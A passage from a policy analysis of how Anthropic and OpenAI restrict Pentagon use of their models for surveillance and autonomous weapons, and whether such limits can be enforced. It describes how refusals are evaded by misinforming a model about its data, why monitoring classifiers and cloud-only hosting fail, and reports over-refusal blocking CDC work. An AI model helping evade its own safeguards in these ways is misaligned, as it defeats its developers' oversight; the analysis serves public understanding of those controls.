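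A better objection is that Congress has known about these purchases for years. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have restricted them, and the Senate did not take it up. If Congress has chosen not to restrict them, it is misleading to say that the law has not caught up. But that choice was about buying data in general, and most of the debate took place before a model could cheaply read everything an agency had bought.

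The Pentagon says there is nothing to dispute. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* reported. OpenAI says the Pentagon told it the same thing during their negotiations. Parnell is right about the law if he means tapping a whole city's phones or forcing a phone company to hand over everyone's location, but his claim is much weaker if it also covers analysing purchased data. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that few laws limit what the government can do with AI, and that some uses may be "widely unpopular, but fully legal".

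Parnell could therefore be sincere and still leave the Pentagon free to profile the city. If the Pentagon does consider such profiling illegal, Anthropic's exclusion would not have restricted it in practice. The Pentagon may have refused because it objected to a supplier setting the rule, and it would have objected to that whatever its plans were.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI tried to settle the question in its contract. The original text restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which left the Pentagon free to use data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The amendment adds such data, so it should rule out profiling the city unless its opening reference to "applicable laws" cancels the restriction. It does not mention public posts, which an agency can copy without buying, but it may still cover them, because the word "including" suggests that purchased data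 is only an example.

The amendment applies only to surveillance that is "intentionally" or deliberately aimed at Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government has for years described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental. Techdirt explains that "incidental" here means that an agency was targeting a foreigner and also picked up Americans' data, which it may then keep, not that it collected the data by accident. Techdirt quotes John Tye, a critic of Executive Order 12333, who called this "a legal loophole that can be stretched very wide". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the same concern about large datasets.

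It makes sense for the contract to refer to intent, because almost any large collection of foreign messages contains some from Americans. Without that reference, the Pentagon could break the contract just by having a model read the collection. Later use of those messages is a harder problem. If a model summarises a foreign company's emails and finds 5,000 messages from Americans, an analyst might ask it a week later for everything about one of them. That request is deliberate, but the government has long argued that it needs no warrant to search messages it has already collected lawfully. OpenAI's published wording does not settle whether such a search counts as surveillance. A clause could settle this by requiring the Pentagon to mask Americans' names and to get a warrant before searching for them.

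Excluding the intelligence agencies reduces this problem. According to Fortune (2026), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the exclusion covers the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The NSA is the main collector of messages under Section 702, so excluding it removes the agency most likely to use a model on them. A supplier can also more easily tell which agencies have accounts than what they do with them. Anthropic instead served intelligence agencies but prohibited one kind of work.

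But the exclusion does not cover other parts of the Pentagon, which can also buy data. The contract is with the Pentagon alone, so neither the exclusion nor the amendment limits how the FBI or ICE may use AI.

### Proposals in Congress

EFF argues that the public should not have to rely on company executives or Pentagon officials to protect its privacy. Slotkin's bill would replace their promises with a statute. Her office said in June 2026 that she had got the bill into the Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill, although she voted against the defence bill as a whole (*Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*). She told NOTUS that its inclusion in the basic text meant both parties supported it (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that would also bar the Pentagon from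 using AI for domestic surveillance.

As introduced, Slotkin's bill lets the defence secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons but not its limits on surveillance. But these surveillance limits have gaps. The bill prohibits using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as protests, so an agency could claim another purpose too. It also does not define an "articulable legal basis", which sounds easier to establish than the probable cause needed for a warrant. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill that negotiators had drawn up from the committee's and the House's versions. The committee did not mention AI in its announcement.

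Congress is also arguing about the underlying surveillance law. Some senior Democrats want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and others oppose renewal without major reforms, Sledge reported in November. Wyden and his allies have long wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. A bipartisan group has reintroduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require law enforcement agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' data, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*. The bill would limit surveillance regardless of which company's AI model an agency used, or whether it used one at all.

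### People abroad

Neither company's red line on domestic surveillance would stop the Pentagon from profiling the residents of Toronto. Amodei expressly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. American law also treats foreigners abroad differently. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a non-resident foreigner's property abroad, and Section 702 is designed to target foreigners.

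One reason to protect a country's own people first is that their government can arrest and prosecute them. It can also use what it learns from files on voters and opponents to stay in power, which threatens the elections that are supposed to control it. The Pentagon has much less power over most people in foreign cities such as Toronto. A second reason is that intelligence agencies exist to watch foreigners, and could do little under a ban that covered everyone.

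This argument is weaker where the United States is at war. A profile may help the armed forces choose whom to attack, and the people there cannot vote against the government that compiled it. Critics who regard privacy as a human right also say it should not depend on nationality. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems made such a complaint, and in 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States. The court found that surveillance under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 went beyond what was strictly necessary and left Europeans without an effective remedy in court.

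In 2022, President Biden ordered that American signals intelligence be necessary and proportionate, and that it take account of everyone's privacy regardless of nationality. An AI developer could put a similar test in its contract with the Pentagon. The test would allow the Pentagon to use a model to look for a spy in Toronto, but not to keep a file on everyone who lives there.

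## Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition, which covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades as well as futuristic ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a red line against autonomous weapons. But the best-documented wartime use of language models by armed forces is for reading intelligence and finding targets before an attack, and neither red line clearly covers that work.

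### Definitions in Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator watches and can call off.

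A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer the weapon to its target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer picks out six tanks on a screen for it to destroy, but autonomous if the officer tells it to destroy any tank of that model in the valley.

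Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the wording had not changed since 2012 and was central to the American position at the UN. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what to activate a weapon, without approving each attack.

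Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text contains no such requirement, as the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). This matters for OpenAI's contract, which keeps the company's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". That clause would exclude all autonomous weapons if the directive required a human in the loop, but it may exclude very few because the directive requires only appropriate judgment.

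### What the directive requires and what it permits

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The officials must check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment and that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commanders intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator. The Pentagon must also review the weapon's legality and test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei over Anthropic's red lines, is one of the three officials who approve development, as under secretary for research and engineering.

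Some weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review, so either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

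The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Tan thinks it most naturally implies that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no report that the country has deployed one. But the Pentagon has not said so directly, and the senior review is a way of authorising them. Tan says Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

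The directive binds only the Pentagon, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objected in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. If a language model broke into a power company's network and shut it down without human approval, the directive would not treat the model as an autonomous weapon. This exclusion matters more for frontier developers than for most arms makers, because frontier models can already write and run code.

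In a memorandum of 5 June, the White House ordered an update to the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that test without a person approving its attacks in advance.

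Congress may write some of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill with rules that stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth announced it on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Despite the name, many of its drones may not be autonomous weapons, because a drone that a pilot flies and fires by remote control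 does not meet the definition of one.

### From office work to the decision to fire

Language models can help an armed force at many points before anyone fires a weapon. The table orders these uses by how much they leave for people to decide.

| What the model does | What people still decide | Status under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, translates and fills in forms | Everything about the use of force | Outside the directive |
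| Summarises intelligence | What the evidence means and whether to act on it | Outside |
| Simulates battles and compares plans | Which plan to follow | Outside |
| Proposes and ranks targets | Which targets to attack | Unclear: semi-autonomous if the software is part of a weapon system, otherwise outside |
| Guides a weapon to a target that a person has selected | The target | Semi-autonomous, without senior review |
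| Selects targets and attacks them | Whether to activate the weapon, where and for how long | Autonomous, with senior review unless exempt |

The best-documented wartime use falls in the middle of this scale. Project Maven began as a way to analyse drone footage and grew into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and supporting targeting decisions. NATO has also bought it. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, Claude was part of Maven and was Central Command's main AI tool, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), which relies on press reports. The paper lists Claude's uses as intelligence assessment, target identification and battle simulation. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February that the strikes had used Claude, hours after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. Palantir's chief executive, Alex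 Karp, confirmed on 12 March that the company was still using the model.

Karp spoke on the record, but much of the other reporting comes from unnamed sources and leaves unclear what "target identification" involved. Claude may have proposed buildings to bomb, or it may have summarised what analysts already knew about buildings they had chosen. Anthropic could not determine which, because it could not directly see how the military used its model.

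Neither use would have crossed Anthropic's red line against "lethal autonomous warfare" if officers chose what to attack. Amodei stressed in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Anthropic's public usage policy is now stricter for ordinary customers and bars them from building any targeting software. OpenAI's red line on high-stakes automated decisions might cover a target list that nobody reviewed, but its published contract rules out such decisions only where existing rules require human approval.

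In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover target-list software even when it runs in an office far from any weapon. But its boundary would be harder to draw, since a weather forecast or a translated message can also contribute to an attack. Tan sees a related gap in what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", where AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps. It is not clear which of the Pentagon's categories such a system would fall into.

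### Reliability, morality and power

Developers have different reasons for keeping their models out of autonomous weapons, and the reason determines when a ban should end.

Anthropic's main objection, which Amodei made in his emails to Michael, is that Claude is not yet reliable enough. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that language models can act against their trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that these risks grow when a model acts with little supervision.

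Better models and good tests could remove this objection, but the tests would have to be large. Suppose the Pentagon wanted 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements. The weapon would need to complete about 3,000 independent trials without an error. If the true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% only at about that number. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

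Even after seeing the results, Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree about the acceptable error rate. The standard in the Department of Defense directive is a level of risk that is acceptable "while meeting mission objectives". It is expressly not the lowest possible level, which a weapon could reach by never attacking anything. That is sensible for an army, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how many mistakes are acceptable in a mission.

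War games in which language models play national leaders, such as the simulated nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne studied in 2026, are more relevant to strategic advice than to autonomous weapons. Researchers can run the same crisis many times, changing the model or one condition, such as a deadline, to see whether threats or attacks become more frequent. But the results depend on which moves the designers allow and how they describe the stakes. A model may also recognise the exercise as a game, and real leaders have to contend with advisers, allies and domestic politics. High rates of escalation would be a good reason not to let a model make decisions in a crisis, but low rates would not show that it was safe to do so. Neither result would show whether a model can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

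The moral objection is that machines should not decide to kill, however accurate they are. In one version of this argument, nobody may kill a person unless someone who understands what it means to take a life has judged that this person may be killed. A machine lacks that understanding, so nobody may leave the decision to it.

The first premise is the weak one. An artillery crew fires at coordinates and kills people whom nobody has considered individually, yet most people who accept war at all accept artillery. A defender of the premise can answer that the crew at least chooses the place and the moment, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon may know neither. This answer is much stronger for a weapon that roams for days than for one that searches a single field for ten minutes. The defender also has to address the possibility that the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. A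 ban would then lead to more civilian deaths, and the case for it would have to be strong enough to justify them.

Another version of the moral objection is that somebody must be accountable when a weapon kills unlawfully. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This rule is clear, and it is fair when the commander could have foreseen the mistake, but when nobody could have, it means either punishing an officer for bad luck or holding nobody responsible.

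Anthropic used some moral language in court, saying that dropping the limits it considered essential would "contradict our deeply held values". This does not mean it believes machines must never decide to kill, since it may consider a limit essential because the model is unreliable. Amodei made a different argument in his January essay, which the court summarised. He called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

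Better models would strengthen Amodei's argument about power. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and a ruler with a reliable autonomous army would not need their consent. In its "constitution", the document describing how Claude should behave, Anthropic similarly writes that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Abiri points out that Anthropic does not necessarily train its military models on this document. So if Anthropic lifted its ban once Claude became reliable, it would still need to answer Amodei's argument.

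OpenAI's reasons are harder to identify. Its account of the agreement states the red line without saying whether autonomous weapons are wrong or merely premature. In its national security principles, OpenAI calls for "appropriate human judgment and accountability" in high-stakes decisions, which is closest to the accountability objection. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, while its contract covers only the cloud. This supports the view that the line will hold but doesn't explain why OpenAI drew it. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the weapons policies in force when the two sides signed it, even if those policies change later. If so, lifting the restriction would require a new agreement, even if models became more reliable.

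Google came closest to refusing on moral grounds. Its exclusion of weapons, which lasted from 2018 to 2025, applied regardless of how well the technology worked.

### Missile defence, lost radio links and mass approval

If a warship detects 20 incoming missiles 27 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second, they arrive in 90 seconds. That gives the crew an average of four and a half seconds per missile. In practice a computer has to choose what to shoot and when, so the defence system is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

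The moral objection hardly applies, because the system aims at missiles, not people. Reliability still matters, since the system might mistake an airliner for an attacker, but the crew can switch it off, and can keep it off in busy airspace. The directive therefore exempts supervised local defence from the senior review. Michael had rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, but the directive draws one that a contract could copy. OpenAI's red line, read literally, makes no exception for missile defence. This probably matters little to the navy, since a large language model is poorly suited to a task that takes seconds and depends on radar.

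A drone that loses its radio link is harder to classify, because its category depends on what the operator did before the link failed. If the operator had already chosen a particular tank, the drone can still attack it as a semi-autonomous weapon, like a homing missile. If the drone starts looking for any enemy tank, it has become autonomous. The directive requires the senior review for weapons that have both modes, so the Pentagon could not avoid the review by calling the autonomous mode a backup.

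The military has a strong reason to want a backup that lets drones operate without a radio link, because an enemy who can jam signals could otherwise disable every drone that needs an operator. A cloud-based model could choose a drone's original target before launch, but it could not help the drone choose a new one after the link was lost.

Tan describes a case between these two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected those tanks, but the drones must now determine which vehicles in the area belonged to the formation. Tan writes that this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike. A workable rule would let the drones attack only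 vehicles they had tracked continuously since the commander's decision, and otherwise require them to return or request a new decision from the commander. The enemy could exploit this rule by hiding briefly, so commanders would probably resist it.

Even when an officer approves every target, the officer can still miss a model's mistakes. Suppose the model proposes 360 targets in a 12-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, the officer has 18 mistakes to catch that day. Two minutes may be enough to spot one if the officer can look at the original images and messages, but not if the screen shows only the model's summary, because the summary may repeat the mistake.

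Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. But the directive defines target selection as "the identification" of a target for attack, and in this case the model does the identifying. The Pentagon could reply that a proposal becomes a target only when the officer approves it, a reading that also fits the text.

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" is too thin to serve as a safeguard. They want officers to be able to reject a model's output without disrupting their work, see which data and model version produced it, and send doubtful cases to a higher level. An army could also check whether the reviews work by having a separate team examine a random sample of approved targets in depth. If the team concluded that about 18 of each day's 360 proposals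 were wrong, and the officer had rejected only two, the approvals would be close to a formality.

By this standard, the captain who switches on a missile defence system in empty waters may exercise more judgment than the officer who approves 360 targets. Yet a ban on autonomous weapons restricts only the captain. A developer worried about reliability or accountability would do better to also set conditions on how people review target lists, such as a minimum time for each target and access to the underlying evidence.

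### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. They set up a group of government experts in 2016. In 2023, the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding agreement by 2026 to ban fully autonomous weapons. The experts were still discussing draft text in 2025. Tan wrote in July 2026 that states had not met the main goals, partly because they disagree about what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

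States also disagree about how much control to require. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, but Australia did not join them. NATO's principles use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording. Tan considers "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous, though it sounds stricter. Britain's defence ministry has used that phrase while explaining that human involvement should suit the context. A treaty could adopt either phrase and still leave each army to decide whether two minutes per target is enough.

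A treaty would bind the states that joined it, not the companies that supply them, but it could still affect developers through their contracts. If the United States joined a treaty requiring human control over each attack, OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons, as published, would probably exclude far more weapons than it does now, without renegotiation.

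## Whether a developer can enforce limits on military use

A limit on military use works only if the developer can prevent forbidden uses or at least detect them. Developers can train a model to refuse, filter and monitor requests, run the model on servers they control, place staff with the customer, write limits into the contract and, as a last resort, cut the customer off. Anthropic relied almost entirely on its contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI says it uses all of these methods.

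### Training the model to refuse

During training, a developer can reward a model for refusing certain requests. The model then tends to refuse them wherever it runs, including on a classified network the developer can't monitor.

Such training fails when the model lacks the facts that make a request forbidden. Amodei made this argument in a staff memo that leaked in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He wrote that a model lacks information about whether a human will review its output or whether the data it is given came from Americans, and that getting around a refusal is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". For example, an analyst could upload the phone records of 10,000 people in Ohio, replace the numbers with codes and tell the model that the records come from Karachi.

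Amodei judged safeguards of this kind to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He wrote this in a memo attacking a rival that had just signed the sort of deal he had refused, and Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March that he had apologised for the memo's tone. The percentages are a guess, but his point about missing facts doesn't depend on them.

Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because disease experts ask about dangerous pathogens. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence. Soldiers and spies make more requests that would look alarming from a member of the public. Since March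 2025 the Pentagon has therefore used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic retrained them to accept tasks that Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*.

The same difference between customers probably explains why Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not cover every government model. Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access" models and says in it that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit". It also told TIME magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the Claude that the military uses, and that perhaps no published rules do. That goes further than Anthropic's statements, which are compatible with Claude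 Gov sharing much of the ordinary model's training. But outsiders cannot tell which refusals Anthropic removed, so the constitution's example of a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters is not evidence of how Claude Gov would behave.

The Pentagon has also tried to reduce refusals by contract. According to The Intercept, the phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, and a separate page shows that both sides signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026. OpenAI says the page with the phrase was only a proposal from the Pentagon. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the released papers is labelled a draft. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon aide, suggested there was "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract. OpenAI may be right, since a draft and a signed contract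 can easily have the same number.

By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. This fits Hegseth's remark in a January speech, quoted by Inside Government Contracts, that the department "will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told his staff on 27 February that the government would not force OpenAI to make the model comply if it refused a task. Such a promise would do little to limit military use if the developer had already trained the model to refuse almost nothing.

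### Filters and monitoring

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that reads requests and answers and estimates how likely each is to break a rule. The developer can set it to block the exchange, alert a person or just keep a record.

The commercial version of Claude has real-time filters that sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. The district court found that the monitor cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores. Only someone on the government's side could use them.

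OpenAI's promised independent checks on its red lines depend on classifiers that it runs and updates itself. The details took longer to settle than the announcement suggested. Days after the deal, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The Decoder reported that the two sides had allowed three months to work out the technical mechanisms.

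Even a good classifier can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because forbidden requests are rare. If military users sent a million requests a day, 100 of them forbidden, a classifier that caught 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 90 violations and about 10,000 innocent requests. Checking them at two minutes each would take 42 people working full time, all with security clearances. If the classifier blocked requests automatically instead, it would interrupt legitimate military work about 10,000 times a day.

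Mass surveillance ought to be easier to catch than a single bad request because it takes so many requests. A classifier that flagged only 1% of them would still raise about ten alarms for every thousand people profiled. This works as long as the classifier's mistakes are independent of one another, which they won't be if an official gives the same false description of the data every time. A description that gets one request past the classifier will probably work for the rest. A developer can also look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as 50,000 similar summaries in one night, but only if it can see the logs.

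### Who runs the model

A developer that runs the model on servers it controls can change a filter or suspend an account, but it loses that control if it hands over a copy. A cloud deployment can follow either arrangement. Cloud companies helped deploy Claude Gov, but Anthropic's part ended once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, Anthropic could not read prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also could not send out small updates, because each new version is a complete replacement that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving.

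Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic also told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no visibility and no "kill switch". The company had a strong interest in saying so, since the Pentagon had called it a security risk partly on the theory that it could interfere with Claude during operations. But the government offered no contrary evidence and later dropped the claim.

| | Claude Gov, from the court record | OpenAI's classified deployment, from OpenAI's account |
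|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Fewer than in commercial Claude | OpenAI supplies no model without safety training |
| Filters | Score prompts but cannot block them | OpenAI runs and updates its own |
| What the developer sees | Neither prompts nor scores | Enough to verify the red lines |
| Control after delivery | None | "Full discretion" over the safeguards |
| Developer's staff | Answer the Pentagon's feedback and requests during testing | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |
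| Main protection | Two bans in the contract | Technical safeguards, with a contract that mostly refers to existing law |

OpenAI's arrangement is much stronger if it works as the company describes, but the evidence for it is weaker. The government had a chance to challenge Anthropic's account of Claude Gov in a lawsuit. The University of Oxford noted that the scope of OpenAI's safeguards was uncertain because nobody had released the contract. The papers that Biddle later obtained do not settle the matter, because the government blacked out all the text of the "System Oversight" section in an amendment of 27 February. The section may describe OpenAI's safeguards or how the Pentagon supervises the system. Biddle found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but he was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

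Tillipman's question whether OpenAI's filters may block lawful requests also remains open. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the fight over wording to a belief that an "all lawful uses" clause would make it illegal even to build such filters.

### Whether cloud hosting rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI claims that its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". An edge device is a computer at the place of use, such as the one on board a drone. The claim depends on OpenAI's models staying off such devices and on a fully autonomous weapon needing its model on board.

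OpenAI can keep its model in the cloud by declining to hand over a copy, but it is not true in general that a model in the cloud cannot control an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the computer is. A drone could send pictures to a data centre, where a model would pick out a vehicle and send back an order to attack it. Delay would not prevent this, because simple tracking software on the drone could follow the vehicle while the model responded. If the model took five seconds, a truck moving at 15 metres a second would have travelled only 75 metres.

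Anthropic had already rejected a similar solution. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, citing a source familiar with the negotiations, reports that someone suggested the Pentagon could promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Anthropic reasoned that there was no longer a sharp boundary between the two, because networks now connect battlefield drones with distant data centres. It also expected the military to keep drones connected to the most powerful models whenever it could.

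OpenAI's restriction to cloud hosting matters because it excludes drones that must find new targets after losing their radio link. If a drone stays connected, OpenAI could notice the use, since a constant stream of images and requests for coordinates looks different from an analyst's work, but a classifier or an engineer would still have to recognise the pattern and stop it. The Pentagon could also have a cloud model write a drone's targeting software and load only that software on board. The company's red line would not clearly apply, because no OpenAI model would be on the drone or directing it.

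### Supplier staff with security clearances

Logs on a classified network are usually classified too, so a developer can monitor use only through employees whom the government has cleared to read them. OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will work with the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It does not specify whether these people will approve requests in advance, read a sample afterwards or only advise.

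The contract papers give more detail about the engineers' other job, helping government staff install and use the system. Under the February amendment, the engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the papers showed engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. An engineer in a command centre may well learn things that no classifier could detect, such as that nobody reads the target lists before approving them. But the engineer depends on the officers' goodwill and is there to make the system useful to them.

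Secrecy law makes it harder to report a problem. A cleared engineer who sees a forbidden use generally may not describe it to a colleague who lacks clearance, even the chief executive. For reporting to work as a safeguard, the developer needs someone who is allowed to hear the report and has the authority to act on it.

Anthropic's experience shows the difficulties a supplier faces when it cannot observe military operations itself. Biddle recounts that Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. On another occasion, an Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor on Claude's use in an operation. The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Anthropic took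 no action, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the comment as one of his reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk, which may discourage other suppliers from asking questions.

### Contract terms and termination

A contract term depends on people on the customer's side to read and obey it, because it cannot detect or block a prohibited use. It still has some effect in a bureaucracy as large as the Pentagon, where a lawyer who finds a plain ban on some use will normally advise against that use. It works less well when officials cannot tell what the ban covers. In an Axios report quoted by Scientific American, one senior official complained of "considerable gray area around" Anthropic's restrictions.

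If the customer breaks the contract, the developer can end it. OpenAI lists this as its remedy and adds that it doesn't expect to need it. A developer that hosts the model can end the contract and switch off access immediately. A developer that has delivered a copy can end the customer's right to use the model, but the model keeps running until the customer removes it.

Removing a model can take months even when the customer wants it gone. President Trump's order to stop using Claude gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to press reports that Abiri cites, the wartime use of Claude continued because the model was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. A demand from Anthropic to stop using Claude would probably not have led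 to faster removal.

Terminating a contract is also too drastic for most breaches. Few companies would give up a contract worth up to $200 million because one office ran a questionable search, and officials know this. A developer that hosts its model can take smaller steps, such as suspending one office's account. The White House memorandum of June 2026 may remove that option for future contracts, because it orders agencies to make sure that no company can block or disable AI that the armed forces depend on.

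### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The clearest case of a supplier cutting off a military customer involves Microsoft and the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

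Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products and announced in May that it had found no evidence of a breach. After the August report, it hired outside lawyers to look again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled those services for the unit and continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

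Microsoft hosted the data and could switch off access, yet it learned of the breach from journalists. It had promised customers not to read their content, so even the second review relied on Microsoft's own business records. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information the company could not get. OpenAI says it monitors how the Pentagon uses its models, which should give it a better chance of noticing a breach. But reporters will find it much harder to learn about work on a classified American network, and their sources there risk prison.

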